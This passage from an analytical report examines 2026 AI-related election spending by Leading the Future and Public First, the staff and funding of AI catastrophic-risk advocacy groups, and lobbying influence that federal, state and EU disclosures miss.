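Bores came second. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote on 23 June. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Lasher had been the favorite, and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had supported him with $10 million. He had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

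Leading the Future's target lost, but the group did not stop his policy. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, and its candidate lost. Lasher might have won anyway, so these results don't show what effect the money had. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly trying to send a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect an attack if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to expect help.

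The spending probably sent other politicians a mixed message. A legislator could conclude that writing an AI law draws an $8 million attack, or that it draws $15 million or more in support. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The attacks also brought new donors to his side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising and campaigning, because he feared that a rich industry would scare candidates into silence.

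Elsewhere, the networks mostly spent on different races. In Texas, American Mission accounted for more than three quarters of AI-related PAC spending on congressional races through mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In Illinois, Think Big backed Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his.

The ads in these races seldom mentioned AI and dealt instead with immigration, health care and Donald Trump. Leading the Future's two arms even contradicted each other. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA," while an ad for a Texas Republican called him a "MAGA warrior" (Koltai 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). A win for a candidate backed by such ads is therefore weak evidence of what voters think about AI rules.

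### The November results

After the primaries the networks spent less, especially on close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still reported $34 million in cash. Its general election spending ended at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become.

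In safe seats the results tell us almost nothing, because the favorites were going to win with or without the money. White's accounts of the election, together with Stan's figure for South Carolina, give these results for the two networks in competitive seats:

| Race | Network and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
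| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | Buckhout won the primary but lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques won the primary but lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in his primary | Ricketts won |

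Public First got good results in two of its three races here, while Leading the Future got none in its two. But Public First spent slightly more on Marques than on its other two races combined. The sums are also uncertain. For South Carolina, White reports nearly $4.1 million in AI money, a total that includes spending on the primary runoff.

Party explains most of the results in the table better than AI policy does. Every bet was for or against a Republican, and four of the five Republicans lost in a good year for Democrats. Public First succeeded in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican, and failed in Alabama, where it backed one. Both results could have happened even if voters hadn't noticed the candidates' views on AI.

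Two smaller pro-safety committees also did well. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout in the North Carolina general election, so the two sides did spend on the same candidate there, though at different stages. Tomorrow Together, a PAC that backs supporters of AI and data center regulation, won all six races it entered, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That record means little without knowing how close the races were.

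### What Fairshake's win rate hides

Fairshake shows how misleading such scores can be. A spokesman for the crypto network said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. (That makes 84 wins in 92 races, slightly different from Fairshake's own count.)

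A committee can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are already sure to win. If Fairshake had given small sums to another 100 such candidates, its win rate on White's count would have risen from 91% to 96% without changing who sits in Congress. Fairshake's record is much weaker when measured in dollars, since about half of the $154.5 million it spent backed candidates who lost.

Classifying races by how close they are avoids this problem, as long as the ratings come from someone other than the committee. White's *Election results* page counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning toward one party. Even in a competitive race, a win does not show that the money caused it. A committee may back a candidate who already has momentum, or may spend most where its candidate is in trouble.

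Fairshake's largest race shows why groups should be careful about taking credit for election results. When the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake said that he was leaving "thanks to our efforts." In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, and he won. Neither result on its own is likely to prove much about whether the industry can end a politician's career.

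White found that crypto and AI super PACs together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive midterm races called by the morning after the election, and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the $74.7 million was the crypto industry's spending in Ohio, so the totals are weak evidence of how AI money performed.

Spending on safe seats may still bring influence. White argues that it rewards loyalty, and that much of the crypto PACs' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A large unspent balance might also frighten lawmakers, which a count of wins wouldn't show. But by the end of the cycle, Leading the Future had just over $20 million left and had lost the competitive general election race on which it spent the most.

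### How the networks read the results

Stan reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." The losses of Leading the Future's candidates fit that claim, but Public First's own loss in Alabama doesn't. Stan also cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most of the Republicans backed by either network lost.

Leading the Future had described a different aim before the vote. It told Curi in October that AI legislation would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about it should build a broad coalition. By then it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. Given that aim, money for safe incumbents of both parties is not wasted, because they will vote on AI bills. The spending will have succeeded if they vote as the network hopes, which the election results cannot show.

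Shaunna Thomas, the director of Guardrails Alliance, set a harder test for her own side. She told Curi that the test was whether candidates who took AI industry money and opposed regulation would lose, and whether people would clearly understand the money as a central reason. The South Carolina race comes closest to meeting it. The winner, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline," so AI was at least part of the campaign.

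The national evidence is less clear. In one poll, 56% of voters put AI and data centers among the main influences on how they voted for Congress, but Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and other issues. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that night. Those votes are much better evidence of opposition to data centers than of support for rules against catastrophic risk.

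## How large are the organizations that advocate catastrophic-risk policy?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), probably the largest of the risk advocates, had 34 employees in spring 2026. Most of the other groups with a known head count had ten or fewer. The table gives the latest figures for ten active groups. The dates differ, and many of the head counts are outsiders' estimates. (A dash marks a detail that none of the sources named in this section gives.)

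| Group | Tax status | Staff | Spending and federal lobbying | Known donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) | 34 (spring 2026) | Spent $2.6 million in 2024; up to $2.8 million of lobbying from April 2024 to early 2026 | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | 4 (2024) | Spent $2.4 million in 2024, including $501,000 on outside lobbyists | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
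| Encode AI | 501(c)(4) | 7 (2025) | $50,000 of lobbying in April–June 2025 | Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies, Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Secure AI Project | 501(c)(4) | – | – | Does not disclose them |
| Future of Life Institute | 501(c)(3), with its own 501(c)(4) | 10 (2025) | – | Vitalik Buterin |
| ControlAI | – | 10 (2025) | – | – |
| Alliance for Secure AI | – | 9 (spring 2026) | Three lobbyists in October–December 2025 | – |
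| PauseAI US | – | 20 (2025, all of PauseAI) | – | – |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 501(c)(3) | 5 (2025, advocacy only) | – | – |
| AI Policy Network | 501(c)(4) | – | Has lobbied Congress since early 2024 | – |

The 2026 headcounts come from *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), whose author spent several weeks mapping the field for MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers. The 2025 headcounts are estimates from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). His figure for PauseAI probably covers the movement worldwide, not just its US group. The 2024 figures come from tax returns on Siviq.

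These groups differ in their goals and in where they lobby. ARI works on present harms as well as catastrophic risk, and Legis1, a service that tracks Congress and lobbying, places it between companies that want light rules and advocates who warn of existential risk. PauseAI US wants a global treaty banning the development of AI that surpasses humans until people know how to control it. The Secure AI Project concentrates on state legislatures, while the AI Policy Network lobbies Congress on national security risks.

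Public First is not in the table because it mainly funds elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts 2026 election spending by AI safety and AI populist super PACs at $44.4 million, about nine times the combined total spending of ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024.

### Small staffs and hired help

A head count leaves out much of what these groups pay for. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had four employees in 2024, but three quarters of its spending was not on pay or benefits. Its return on Siviq lists $501,237 for lobbying, $476,914 for legal work and $765,098 for other outside services. Some of the lobbying money may have been spent at the state rather than federal level, since the fund also co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, that year.

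ARI's spending grew from $23,064 in 2023 to $2.6 million in 2024, when it had eight employees and paid two outside firms $467,500 for lobbying. Its 2024 revenue was $5.2 million, but that included $3.1 million in pledges that donors had not yet paid. At the end of the year, ARI had only about $30,000 in net assets free of donor restrictions.

*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* puts ARI's 2026 spending at probably more than $20 million. This looks high for 34 employees. At its 2024 rate of about $324,000 per employee, ARI would spend about $11 million. The estimate could still be right if ARI now spends heavily on advertising or consultants, or if the figure includes an affiliated charity. ARI's tax return for 2026 may not appear until late 2027.

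ARI's total lobbying spending is also uncertain. Legis1 puts it at $2.81 million since April 2024 and lists payments to three firms, including $140,000 to Navigators Global. But ARI's tax return shows that it paid Navigators $240,000 in 2024 alone. Either some of the firm's work fell outside the LDA's definition of lobbying, or Legis1 missed some reports.

The $2.81 million could also be too high. If Legis1 counted the three firms' $980,000 twice, the real total is about $1.8 million.

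Congress.wiki, another tracker, lists $90,000 across three filings for Encode AI. That total is more likely to be too low than too high. The recent filings on the page all come from an outside firm, TheGroup DC, so the total probably leaves out Encode AI's own reports, such as the $50,000 one described earlier.

Some of the advocates' lobbyists know Congress well. In 2024 the two in-house lobbyists at Americans for Responsible Innovation were a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and a former senior counselor in the White House budget office. At the end of 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI Action named three lobbyists, one of whom had worked for two Democratic senators. A lobbying report for April to June 2026, signed by Jeffrey H. Starr and filed from an address in Dover, Delaware, lists seven people working on "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence,"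 among other subjects. Two of the seven are former congressmen, including Chris Stewart of Public First.

At least one funder also lobbies. According to Legis1, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund filed two lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026. Each lists $110,000, the same firm and the same four lobbyists. The fund spent $220,000 if the reports cover separate work, or $110,000 if one duplicates the other.

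### How many people work on AI policy, and how many of them advocate?

McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 500 full-time workers held non-technical AI safety jobs in 2025, and another 600 worked in technical research. He found organizations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on AI safety.

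In 2022 he estimated the non-technical figure at 100, but the field probably didn't grow fivefold in three years. His new data show growth of roughly 30% a year, which would imply about 230 people in 2022. Much of the apparent growth must come from finding more organizations and counting them differently.

The 500 also work for a mix of organizations. McAleese's published list adds up to 489 people, of whom 85 work for government bodies: the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Another 20 work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. McAleese counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of the center's work dealt with the risks of very advanced AI. McAleese agreed that he might have overestimated in some cases.

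Only 79 of the 489 work for organizations he labels as advocacy. Another 223 work for organizations he labels as governance, and 161 for organizations he labels as research. The other 26 do forecasting, support whistleblowers or monitor AI companies.

Former staff of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that closed in 2025, have argued that AI governance employs three researchers for every advocate, and possibly five. McAleese's list is a rough check on that claim:

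- If only the "research" organizations count as researchers, the ratio is about two to one.
- If the "governance" organizations count as researchers as well, it is nearly five to one.

Three to one falls inside that range, but McAleese's categories are too loose to support a precise figure. He puts Encode AI, which lobbies Congress, under governance and Open Philanthropy, which makes grants, under research. His advocacy category includes the AI Futures Project, which is best known for forecasts. His list also omits ARI, the Secure AI Project, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, so it must undercount American advocates.

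A single organization can also do both advocacy and research, so a count that gives each one a single label misses the mix. ARI's 2024 tax return reports program spending of $1.36 million on advocacy and lobbying and $542,000 on policy research. ARI therefore spent about two and a half times as much on advocacy as on research, though it classifies some of what it tells lawmakers as research.

The mapping project for MATS should give better numbers, since it set out to find the head count and annual spending of every AI safety organization. MATS planned to publish a formal report later in 2026. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, any such head count risks counting people who work at several organizations more than once and missing contractors, who often aren't on staff lists.

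### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) that openly asked Congress for strong laws against catastrophic risk. It launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Much of the original team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires that winter. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in 2025 that CAIP had averaged about six full-time positions and had reached its full staff of ten only that January.

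CAIP's main proposal was a model bill, which it published in April 2024 and revised a year later to appeal more to Republicans. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced AI systems to undergo private audits, and allowed a small government office to block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate. It would also have made developers liable for catastrophic harm and required large data centers to verify their customers' identities.

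In less than two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, or roughly 200 hours at the half hour Green-Lowe described as typical. He also wrote that CAIP met about once a quarter with most of the staffers responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. That is hard to reconcile with the total of 406, because quarterly meetings with the offices of even half of Congress's 535 voting members would add up to more than 1,000 a year. He may have meant a smaller group of staffers on the key committees, or only CAIP's last few months.

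The meetings had some effect on draft legislation. Green-Lowe reported that three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, such as giving a safety office more power. He declined to name the offices because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check the claim. None of the three bills passed. CAIP was also the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for labs that sell synthetic DNA. Several offices invited CAIP to propose AI safety measures for the annual defense and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen.

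By then CAIP was running out of money. Green-Lowe warned that it would shut down within 30 days unless donors stepped in, and it closed later in 2025.

Former staff and people close to the funders disagree about why. One former staff member set out to blame the funders but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funding world. In this account, CAIP hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders also disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early.

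The same former staff member still thought that funders had set the bar for advocacy too high. Funders worry that a clumsy advocate could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals, whereas a failed research project usually just wastes money. They also worry that a weak group could take up meetings that a better one would have used well. The former staff member replied that AI was becoming a partisan issue anyway, and that a staffer who has already heard about catastrophic risk is more likely to take the next meeting.

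The funders' behavior supports parts of both accounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, backed CAIP several times, so not every funder avoided it. ARI grew from eight employees to 34 in about two years with money from Coefficient Giving, so the largest funder was willing to pay for advocacy. But ARI has a broader and more moderate agenda than CAIP.

Funders might therefore have turned CAIP down because it was badly run, or because it asked bluntly for binding laws against catastrophic risk. Seeing how funders treated a well-run group with the same agenda would help distinguish these explanations, but the former staff member knew of no such group when CAIP closed. Both detailed accounts of the closure come from people who worked at CAIP and were trying to raise money for advocacy.

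### How much of the money goes to advocacy?

CAIP's former staff member also claimed, based on a rough calculation, that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. Public grant lists suggested a share below 2%, but funders don't publish every grant and may be especially likely to leave out political ones. After allowing for this, the staff member was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the funding suggested 2.5% as a best guess. If total AI safety spending was $800 million, which was also a guess, that share would be about $20 million a year.

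The $20 million figure is plausible, since ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund alone had revenue of $8.8 million in 2024, including ARI's unpaid pledges. The percentage is much less certain because estimates of total spending ranged from $400 million to $2 billion, so $20 million could be anywhere from 5% to 1% of the total. The calculation also covered only direct advocacy of the kind that 501(c)(4) groups do, and a wider definition would give a larger share.

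Legal rules explain part of the gap between research and advocacy. Many foundations, workplace matching programs and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which donors recommend grants) cannot or will not support 501(c)(4) groups, and gifts to these groups are not tax-deductible. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, leaves such groups out of its AI recommendations. A funder who values advocacy and research equally could therefore still fund mostly research.

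Total giving was set to rise sharply in 2026. The table uses funders' grant lists, announcements and websites from mid-2026 and covers all their AI safety grants, including those for technical research.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
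| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Five smaller funders | $51 million | $80 million |
| Total | $541 million | $1.78 billion |

The total more than triples, but these figures probably exaggerate the increase. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure includes only grants it made public, while its 2026 figure is an expected total. Longview's 2026 figure assumes Longview will move as much money in the second half of the year as in the first. The totals may also count some money twice, because large funders sometimes give through smaller ones.

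It would be odd to count all of the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million as support for the risk advocates, because the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and the money is also meant for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Without the $250 million, the 2026 total is $1.53 billion, still nearly three times the 2025 figure.

None of these totals shows how much will reach advocacy groups. If the share stayed at 2.5%, advocacy would get about $45 million in 2026. ARI would account for almost half of that if it spends $20 million a year.

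### The criticism that a few rich people pay for it

Risk advocacy depends on a few wealthy donors. Coefficient Giving made about three quarters of the 2025 grants in the table, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a very large grant to the Future of Life Institute, which has supported Encode AI.

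One donor can matter a great deal to one group. Impala, a grants database, lists a single grant of $2.9 million to ARI from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, equal to more than half of ARI's revenue in 2024. (An AI-written summary on the same page puts the fund's support at $16.8 million, over three times ARI's revenue that year, so it is either wrong or covers a longer period.)

Conservative critics object to the donors' politics as well as their wealth. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) describes campaigns by Encode AI and the Secure AI Project in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. In all three states, the groups registered lobbyists before Republican legislators introduced AI safety bills. In Nebraska, they spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying between January and mid-March. Encode AI's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of the group's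 money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire. The Secure AI Project's leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy.

Both groups replied that they work with both parties. The Secure AI Project added that the public overwhelmingly supports AI guardrails in every state where it works, and that this probably explains why so many elected officials approach the group.

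The article's evidence shows that the groups coordinated with each other and probably with the bills' sponsors, which is how lobbying for a bill usually works. It doesn't show that liberal donors shaped the bills' requirements, which are mainly that AI companies write and publish safety plans. But the appeal to public opinion would be stronger if it relied on neutral polls. In Utah, Encode AI commissioned the poll itself and used the results in a mass texting campaign.

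The Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders can't judge how independent it is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's public tax return also withholds donors' names, as the law allows. Legislators who hear from several of these groups can't easily tell whether the groups represent separate constituencies or share a single funder.

Advocates can point out that their election money now comes from a wider base. International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026) lists researchers, tech workers and individual donors among those backing candidates who favor stronger safeguards. Many of these donors are industry insiders, though. Anthropic's executives and employees supplied much of what Public First PAC raised in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Leading the Future has only a handful of donors, so its claim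 to broad support is no stronger.

Some advocacy groups treat their narrow base of support as a weakness to fix. The Secure AI Project has asked for donations of any size to show broader support. CAIP had been recruiting students at 25 colleges and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in the fall of 2025, but it closed before then.

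## What influence do US federal filings leave out?

Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. It also spent nearly $30 million on California politics, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Most of the California money does not appear in Meta's federal reports, which mainly cover direct contact with federal officials and the work that supports it.

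Risk advocates also do work that federal reports leave out. Some of the unreported activity by industry and risk advocates appears in other public records, such as state registers, but some leaves no public record.

### Errors in the reports themselves

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO drew 101 quarterly reports at random from July 2024 to June 2025 and asked the lobbyists for supporting documents. It estimated that lobbyists could document the income or expenses on 94% of reports. On about 2% of those, the reported amount was off by $10,000 or more. The dollar totals are therefore probably accurate for the activities they cover.

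The details about people are less reliable. Lobbyists could document everyone they had listed for only about 80% of reports. About 22% of reports (plus or minus nine percentage points) may have left out a lobbyist's past federal job. Filers have to disclose these jobs only when a lobbyist first appears for a client, so a blank entry on a later report doesn't show that the person never worked in government.

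Enforcement mostly involves pursuing missing reports. Congressional officials sent the US Attorney's Office in Washington 12,391 referrals for reports due from 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, lobbyists had filed the required reports in about 46% of those cases. The office had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, and called in prosecutors as needed.

The law does not require GAO to look for people who should have registered and didn't, or to check whether a report covers all of a filer's lobbying. The 94% figure is reassuring about the sums lobbyists disclosed, but it doesn't measure unreported lobbying.

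### Contacts that nobody has to report

An employee can meet officials often without reaching the 20% time test for registration. The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings with congressional offices took roughly 200 hours over nearly two years, or about 25 hours a quarter. If one full-time employee had attended every meeting, the meetings would have taken about 5% of her time. Preparation also counts, but she would have needed about three hours of it for each hour of meetings to reach 20%. This example doesn't imply that the center avoided registering. A large company can more easily keep each employee under 20% by dividing the meetings among more people.

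Chief executives rarely spend close to 20% of their working time on lobbying, the threshold for being named as a lobbyist in federal filings. In February 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg lobbied US senators to push back against European technology laws, according to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), an analysis by the German campaign group LobbyControl. Even if Meta included the cost of the trip in its lobbying expenses, it would not have to name him as a lobbyist. The cost would also be a poor measure of the meetings' value, since a senator will probably make time for Zuckerberg more readily than for any of Meta's 89 registered lobbyists.

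Companies also try to influence regulators through formal proceedings. Data centers need a lot of electricity, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets many of the rules for connecting them to the grid. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to act quickly on those connections. Tanglis and O'Grady report that data center companies increasingly use the consultations around FERC's decisions, which don't appear in lobbying data.

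One of these consultations takes place at PJM Interconnection, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. The consulting firm of Rich Glick, a former FERC chairman, represents the Data Center Coalition there. Another former commissioner, Allison Clements, is a partner at a consulting firm that promotes data centers. Tanglis and O'Grady also point to Neil Chatterjee, a former chairman who advises a company that makes tools for electric utilities, though his connection to AI is looser.

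These cases are good evidence that the industry hires people who know the regulator. They have little direct connection to rules for AI models, though faster grid connections would let companies build computing capacity sooner. Risk advocates also hire former officials, and two former members of Congress founded Public First.

### Gifts, dues and think tanks

After the 2024 election, Donald Trump dropped the tradition of limiting gifts to the presidential inauguration. The Campaign Legal Center says that AI companies were among the businesses that rushed to give, and that the industry's early spending on Trump brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. Inaugural committees must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so the gifts are public, but they don't count as lobbying expenses. The gifts alone don't prove that Trump would have chosen different AI policies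 without them.

Trade-association dues can hide which company is paying for lobbying. According to GAO, an association must identify a member only if it gives more than $5,000 a quarter for lobbying and takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling the work. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, belong to the Data Center Coalition, but its lobbying total doesn't show how much either contributed. A company's own figure can therefore be too low, though a count of the whole industry still captures this money if it includes the association.

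Think tanks can argue for a funder's position without registering as its lobbyists. In 2025 the Center for Data Innovation, which LobbyControl describes as funded by large technology companies, published a blog post urging the Trump administration to "fight back against EU laws." The post was mainly about privacy fines, and the center's staff may have held the same view without the funding. But readers who didn't know about the funding could have taken the post for an independent opinion.

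The risk advocates' donors probably rely more on this route, relative to their lobbying. They pay for research at nonprofits and universities. Stephen McAleese's list of AI safety organizations had between two and five researchers for every advocate. When a Senate aide uses a donor-funded paper on dangerous AI capabilities to draft a bill, no lobbying report records the donor's contribution. Lobbying reports also leave out grants that pay for policy fellows in government offices.

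### Advertising and secret donors

Organizations that use the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own definitions leave appeals to the public out of the lobbying expenses they report. These appeals can cost far more than lobbying. In July 2026, Public First Action announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress who favored AI "security and accountability" (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). That is more than five times the highest estimate of what Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) spent on federal lobbying from April 2024 to early 2026. FEC reports would show the part of the $15 million that paid for election ads, but not necessarily the rest.

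The name on a campaign may not reveal who is behind it. The Washington Examiner reports that Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which are based in Washington and San Francisco, run a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety. Meta coordinated a campaign called "EU needs AI," whose open letter claimed to speak for European businesses. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it.

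Both sides use 501(c)(4) groups, which can keep their donors secret. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, much of it from donors other than Anthropic, whom it doesn't have to name. On the other side, Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed about $74 million more for the second half of 2025 than its super PACs reported to the FEC. Some of that $74 million may have been pledges, and the two figures cover different periods. Still, the two sides' totals from unnamed donors could be similar, unlike their lobbying spending.

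### Searching reports for "AI"

Lobbying forms have issue categories such as taxes, health and defense, but none for AI. Filers choose one of those categories and describe their AI work in a free-text box, so anyone who wants to count AI lobbying has to search those descriptions for keywords.

A search for "artificial intelligence" misses filers that lobby on AI but don't use the phrase in their reports. In 2025, for example, a company might have lobbied only on the part of H.R. 1 that would have overridden state AI laws, and its report might have named only the bill.

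Other reports inflate the total for AI lobbying, because a search for AI counts the client's whole fee. If AI is one of twenty issues in a retailer's $200,000 contract, an even split would assign only $10,000 to AI.

Tanglis and O'Grady note that the 3,570 AI lobbyists they counted would have put AI fourth among the issue areas OpenSecrets ranks, behind the federal budget, taxes and health, though they add that the figures are not directly comparable. The count is good evidence that AI comes up in many conversations in Washington, but weak evidence of how much effort goes into lobbying on it.

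The exaggeration mostly affects the industry side, because large companies lobby on dozens of subjects, while AI makes up most of what risk advocates report. The reports that word searches miss could offset some of this, since data center developers are probably more likely than nonprofits to describe their work as energy policy. On balance, the searches probably overstate the industry's lead in lobbying on AI itself.

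### State capitals

Technology companies involved in AI and cryptocurrency spent more than $39 million on California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom. Meta accounted for about three quarters of it. In July, Meta moved $20 million to its own new committee, which supports candidates who want fewer AI rules. Meta and Google also gave $5 million each to another committee, California Leads, which still had more than $9.5 million at the end of the year. Much of the $39 million was therefore for later elections.

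Direct lobbying cost much less. The table sets each company's California lobbying beside its federal lobbying for the same year.

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | California lobbying, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | at least $4.6 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $16.6 million | over $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | over $155,000 |
| Anthropic | $3.0–3.5 million | over $200,000 |
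| Andreessen Horowitz | $1.0 million (outside firms only) | $300,000 |

These five companies together spent roughly $9 million. That is a small part of all lobbying spending in California, which reached a record $545 million in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025). But a single fight can sharply raise a company's total. Google spent $10 million in 2024, when it opposed AI rules and a bill to fund journalism.

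Counts of California lobbying, like federal ones, can differ because they don't all include the same spending. Capitol Weekly's *Special interests spent nearly $530 million on lobbying firms this cycle* covers payments to outside firms but not the wages of in-house lobbyists, so it understates spending by companies with large teams of their own.

The risk advocates' spending in California is harder to isolate, partly because the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's tax return doesn't separate state from federal lobbying. TechEquity, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation but works mainly on economic inequality rather than catastrophic risk, spent nearly $200,000 on state issues in 2025, about as much as Anthropic spent on lobbying in California.

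Modest sums may buy more influence in smaller states. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska in early 2026, about as much as Encode AI reported for federal lobbying in one quarter of 2025. The Washington Examiner calls this a considerable sum for a state campaign, and the figure doesn't include the groups' own staff time.

Both sides have also given money connected to legislators who write AI safety bills. Encode AI gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, in January 2026, days before he introduced a bill the group supported. In June 2025, Google gave a nonprofit $10,000 at the request of Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, which imposed requirements on makers of large AI models. Neither gift is evidence that money changed a legislator's position, because Fiefia had probably settled on his bill before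 he received the money, and Wiener's bill regulated companies like Google.

Californians call gifts like Google's "behested payments," and the state requires officials to disclose them. Meta made 34 of them in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, some at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom. His spokesman told CalMatters that such gifts do not influence the governor's decisions. They do give a company a reason to stay in touch with an official's office, and a lobbying total would not show this.

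New York keeps its own lobbying records, so federal totals leave out any money that companies spent in Albany to weaken the RAISE Act before the governor signed it in December 2025.

FEC figures also leave out most money for state elections. More than $20 million in AI money had gone to state races by August 2026, mostly from Meta and Google, according to a Tech Oversight count that Jenkins cites. This may be why one tracker of the 2026 elections had found only $1.9 million in spending by Meta. In the Florida governor's race, the rival networks Leading the Future and Public First both supported Byron Donalds. Leading the Future pledged $5 million, and Public First ran ads citing his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws.

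### The European Union

Technology companies and their associations spend about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023, according to research by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). Over the same two years, the number of full-time technology lobbyists rose from 699 to 890, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*.

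In 2026 LobbyControl published a much lower figure, €73 million, because it counted only the 23 technology companies and associations that declared at least €1 million each. They had increased their budgets by 57.8% since 2020. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Both totals cover lobbying on privacy, competition and online platforms as well as AI, and the larger one includes companies such as the telecoms operator Telefónica.

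Companies report these figures themselves to the EU Transparency Register. Each company chooses a band, such as €500,000 to €599,999, and updates its entry at least once a year on no fixed date, so a total can mix different financial years. LobbyControl normally uses the bottom of each band, which makes its totals slightly too low. The register is voluntary and carries no fines for false entries. It also defines lobbying broadly to include indirect work, so a company's figures for Brussels and Washington don't measure quite the same thing.

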